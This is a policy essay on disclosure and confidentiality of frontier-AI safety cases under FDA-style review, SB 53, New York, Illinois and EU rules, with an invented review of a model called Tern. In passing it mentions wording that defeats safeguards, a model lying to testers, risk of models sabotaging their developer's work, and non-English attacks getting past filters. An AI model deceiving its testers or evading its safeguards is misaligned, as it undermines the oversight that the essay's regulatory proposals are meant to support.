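FDA keeps a drug file secret mainly so that competitors can't use it. After approval, patents and periods of exclusivity protect the company, and FDA can publish much more. A safety case for a frontier AI model would contain commercial secrets too. But some of the information in it could help people do harm, and that information would still be dangerous after a regulator approved the model.

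### Why a developer might withhold part of a safety case

A safety case may explain how the developer trained the model, what data it used and how its safeguards work. Competitors could copy these trade secrets, but most lose their value quickly. If rivals catch up within months, a training method that is secret today may be common knowledge in a year. A regulator could withhold such details at first and publish them later, much as FDA does with trial data.

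That schedule would not suit information that helps attackers, such as the exact wording that defeats a safeguard. Publishing the wording just after approval could be worse than publishing it before, because people could try it on a model they have access to. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the wording becomes fairly harmless, unless it also works on other models. If, during a test, a model wrote usable instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions would stay dangerous for decades.

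Some findings would embarrass the developer if published but would give competitors no method to copy and attackers very little help. For example, the model may have lied to the testers, staff may have objected to the launch, or the developer may have run only half the tests it promised.

FDA's legal categories don't reliably separate embarrassing findings from commercial secrets. Under *Argus Leader*, commercial information can be confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, as companies usually do with bad news. In a 1983 case about FDA's records on artificial eye lenses, a federal appeals court held that embarrassing publicity did not count as competitive harm, but *Argus Leader* has since rejected the test that court was applying. An AI law would therefore need to state that a test result is not confidential just because it is unfavorable.

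A single page can raise all these concerns. Suppose a transcript shows a model giving a tester usable advice on how to make a toxin. The regulator could remove the advice and the tester's wording but still publish that the safeguards failed in 3 of 500 attempts.

| Content | Main reason to withhold it | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and costs | Competitors could copy them | After a fixed period, perhaps a year |
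| Wording that defeats a safeguard | Attackers could use it | After developers fix every model it works on |
| Instructions for a weapon | Attackers could use them | Never |
| Questions in a private test | Developers could train models on them | When testers retire the test |
| Failure rates, abandoned tests and staff objections | Embarrassment | With the decision |

### What developers disclose now

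Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. It typically gives scores and some examples but leaves out most transcripts and the more dangerous test questions. A few developers also publish risk reports, which are closer to safety cases. In October 2025 Anthropic published one on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, with some passages redacted. METR reviewed the report with access to material the public did not get. The review was a useful check, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and was not required to allow an outside review at all.

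The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made some of this disclosure compulsory. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

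Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These grounds for redaction suit AI better than FDA's do, but California has no equivalent of FDA's reviewers. The developer does the redacting and does not have to send the state the original. Because the law requires only summaries, the developer can hide an awkward detail more easily by leaving it out, and readers will see no redaction to ask about.

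Under SB 53, a developer that makes a materially misleading statement risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, since they may be the only people who know what a summary omits.

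California does receive some information in confidence. About every three months, large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's public records law does not cover either kind of report.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a first step that will produce evidence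 for later policy, and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

New York will apply almost the same redaction rules from 1 January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports, and large developers will pay its costs, much as drug companies pay for FDA's reviews. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write rules, which California's office lacks. The department could use that power to ask for fuller summaries. DWT also warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

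Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire auditors from 2028 and show them unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. A developer may require its auditor to read this material on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions, and a summary of the findings.

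The state's officials also receive only the redacted report. A private auditor in Illinois will therefore see more than the government, whereas FDA sees the whole file and decides what everyone else may read. The auditor also has a narrower job than an FDA reviewer, since it checks whether the developer has obeyed the act and followed its own safety framework, not whether the model is safe enough to release. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, under which a company must disclose the facts and investors judge them.

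The European Union has the closest equivalent to FDA's confidential file. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. They publish summaries only "as necessary", according to LexBlog. The transparency chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) says anyone who receives a developer's model documentation must keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

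On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

| | What the public gets | Who must receive unredacted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nobody |
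| New York, from 2027 | Much the same | Nobody |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | The auditor |
| EU code of practice | Summaries "as necessary" | The AI Office, which gets the model report |

### Adapting FDA's procedures

An approval agency would first need to publish what developers must show. The three state laws instead hold each developer to a framework it wrote itself, so a company that promises little can easily comply. A common standard might require, for example, that a person with no training in biology be unable to complete the hardest steps of making a pathogen, even with the model's help. The agency could keep its test questions secret and revise the standard after public comment, as FDA does with guidance. The standard would need to be precise enough to keep officials from deciding as they liked, but a precise standard might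 be out of date within a year.

The confidential file would need better protection than a drug file. If someone stole a drug file, the sponsor would lose money, but a thief who broke into an AI regulator's archive might find the known weaknesses of every leading model. Reviewers could read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices, under rules like those in Illinois. But if they can't take notes or make copies, they will struggle to do the detailed reanalysis that makes FDA's review valuable, so the agency would probably need isolated computers of its own.

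FDA's statisticians rerun a sponsor's analysis without the sponsor watching. Reviewers of an AI safety case may have to work on the developer's computers, because the model is too large or too valuable to move. The developer could then see which attacks the reviewers tried and block only those. The reviewing agency would have to keep the developer's staff from reading the reviewers' logs until the review ended, which would be hard to enforce on the developer's own machines.

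An advisory panel could meet in public to discuss whether the tests were suitable and how much risk was acceptable. Members with security clearance could then examine the attacks in a closed session. FDA seldom closes a whole meeting, but an AI panel might have to do most of its work in private, and the public would hear only generalities. Unlike FDA's committees, the panel could publish the vote it took in closed session and say whether the secret evidence had changed the result. The agency would also struggle to find members without conflicts of interest, since many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one.

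The agency could publish its reviewers' reports after an approval, as FDA does. It could also give the reason for each redaction and an expiry date for trade secrets. De Mooy wants the government to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or limited deployment, and to explain in writing how it applied published standards. She would keep specific technical findings secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She would require an agency that failed to report to notify Congress or an inspector general.

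Publishing the reports carries a risk that FDA doesn't face. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a future model might learn to recognise a safety test from the agency's description of it. The agency could describe the test in general terms, but outsiders would then have less to check.

A refusal would be harder to publish. The letter would probably describe flaws that the developer had not yet fixed and that might also affect its models already in use. The agency could announce the refusal and its general reason immediately, then release the details after the developer fixed the flaws. Thieves might still learn which unreleased model to steal from even a general reason, such as weak safeguards against biological misuse. But if the agency said nothing, the public would depend on the developer's account, and drug companies left most of FDA's reasons out of their own accounts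 of refusals.

Outsiders would also need a way to report a dangerous flaw without publishing it. FDA's citizen petitions are too public and too slow for reporting a working attack. Amazon's chief executive could take his company's findings about Anthropic's safeguards straight to the Treasury Secretary, but most researchers can't do that. California accepts incident reports from the public, but its definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a newly discovered way around a safeguard usually wouldn't count.

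An AI agency could accept confidential petitions and promise petitioners an answer within a week. Rivals might file petitions to cause delay, as some drug companies did against generics, so the agency should ask who is paying for each one.

### An invented case

In this invented example, Congress has created an AI agency and given it 60 days to review each frontier model. A developer called Northlake wants to release a model called Tern. In its safety case, Northlake argues that Tern's safeguards would stop a malicious user from getting help with a biological weapon. Northlake's testers tried to defeat the safeguards 500 times and, by their count, succeeded twice (0.4 percent).

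| Date | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Northlake submits its file and gives reviewers access to Tern | Nothing |
| 8 February | The agency accepts the file as complete | A notice naming Northlake and Tern |
| 8 March | Reviewers send Northlake a list of problems | Nothing |
| 11 March | The advisory panel receives its briefing documents | The documents, with trade secrets and attack methods removed |
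| 18 March | The panel meets | The morning session, then the result of the closed afternoon vote |
| 2 April | The agency decides | The decision, its conditions and a short explanation |
| 2 May | The agency publishes its reviewers' reports | The reports, with a reason for each redaction |
| 2 April 2028 | Protection for most trade secrets expires | More detail on how Northlake trained Tern |

When the reviewers read the 500 transcripts, they find that Northlake counted partial answers as refusals. In 11 of those cases Tern gave useful help before it stopped, so the safeguards failed 13 times (2.6 percent), not twice. The reviewers also find that customers could weaken the safeguards by training Tern on their own data. Northlake improves its filter, and the agency approves Tern on condition that customers cannot retrain it.

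Suppose the law also requires a 30-day comment period on a redacted summary of the safety case. Northlake submits the summary with its file, and the agency spends a week checking the redactions. It publishes the summary on 8 February and takes comments until 10 March, while its reviewers continue their work.

Commenters cannot find the scoring error, because the summary reports two failures in 500 attempts but leaves out the transcripts. Several ask about retraining, which the reviewers are already examining. But the summary lists the nine languages Northlake used to test the safeguards, and a computer scientist in Nairobi points out that Swahili is not among them. The reviewers try 100 attacks in Swahili, and 12 succeed. The decision moves from 2 April to 16 April so that Northlake can fix the problem and the agency can answer the comments.

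| | Closed review | Comment during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 April | 16 April |
| First public account of the evidence | 11 March | 8 February |
| Main risk of leaks | Panel documents and people with access to the file | The same, plus an earlier summary that may reveal gaps in testing |
| Scoring error | Reviewers catch it | Reviewers catch it, but commenters cannot |
| Retraining flaw | Reviewers catch it | Reviewers catch it, and commenters suspect it |
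| Weakness in Swahili | Caught only if someone notices it at the panel stage | A commenter catches it |

If the agency opened the comment period only after finishing its own review and then took 14 days to respond, it would decide on 16 May, 44 days later than without comment. Running the comment period during the review would avoid most of that delay. Assuming competitors catch up in six months, a 14-day delay would use up about 8 percent of Northlake's lead, and a 44-day delay about 24 percent.

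The panel's briefing documents might list the languages too. The computer scientist would then have only a week to notice the gap, and the agency would not be required to answer her.

The list of languages that helped her could also help an attacker. Nobody outside could exploit the gap in Tern before its release, and the agency could wait for the fix before publishing the summary. But Northlake's older models are already on sale and may have the same weakness, so the agency would also have to check what the summary revealed about them.

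### The argument over public comment

The best reason to invite comments is that no agency can employ an expert in every language, disease and industrial control system. A hospital's security engineer knows how long the hospital takes to fix a software flaw. A virologist may know that a step the developer considers difficult has become easy. These people could improve a review without seeing the model's training data or a working attack.

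Drug companies already get much of this help before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell note that professional scientists and statisticians routinely help design and analyse drug trials, and that approval regulation assumes outside experts have access to information about the product and its tests. AI developers often design their safety tests with much less outside scrutiny, so mistakes that colleagues would catch early in a drug trial may go unnoticed until a regulator reviews the tests. Public comment could partly make up for the missing scrutiny.

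Public comment could also help people trust the decision. Unlike a patient who can decline a drug, people can't opt out of an epidemic that a model helped someone start. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. Requiring the agency to answer comments would also make it harder for officials to favour or punish a company for political reasons, because outsiders could compare the agency's replies across models.

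The main objection is that commenters cannot judge evidence they are not shown. If the agency removes everything an attacker could use, the summary may contain little besides the developer's claims. In the invented case, no commenter could have found the scoring error, which made the safeguards look more than six times as effective as they were. Preparing a large file for publication also takes so long that the public may get the most useful data too late, as FDA found with modified-risk tobacco applications.

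The agency might also receive far more comments than it could read. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made it easy to write millions of comments that all look different. A company could also raise dozens of plausible technical points to slow a competitor down, and an agency with a duty to respond would have to work through them.

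Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. If a new model has better safeguards than the one it replaces, people will keep using the older one while the agency reads comments. Defenders may also need the new model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

Security is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous detail once it is online. Commenters could themselves leak such a detail by attaching a working attack to a comment, so the agency would have to screen every comment before posting it, which would take staff away from the review.

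These objections apply much less to public comment on the agency's general testing standards. The computer scientist could have asked for tests in Swahili when the agency published its draft standards, months before Northlake applied. Nobody would have had to redact a safety case, and no product would have been held up. The agency could then let a few outside experts with security clearance read each confidential file and publish whether they agreed with its conclusion. It would still miss some problems that depend on a particular model, such as an unusual new tool or an unexpected group of customers.

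Nobody knows how often commenters would find such problems, so it is unclear whether a comment period on each model is worth two more weeks. An agency could find out fairly safely by using models that developers have withdrawn, after checking that their flaws do not affect current ones. It could publish redacted summaries of the old safety cases, take comments for 30 days and compare the flaws commenters identify with those that reviewers and users had already found.
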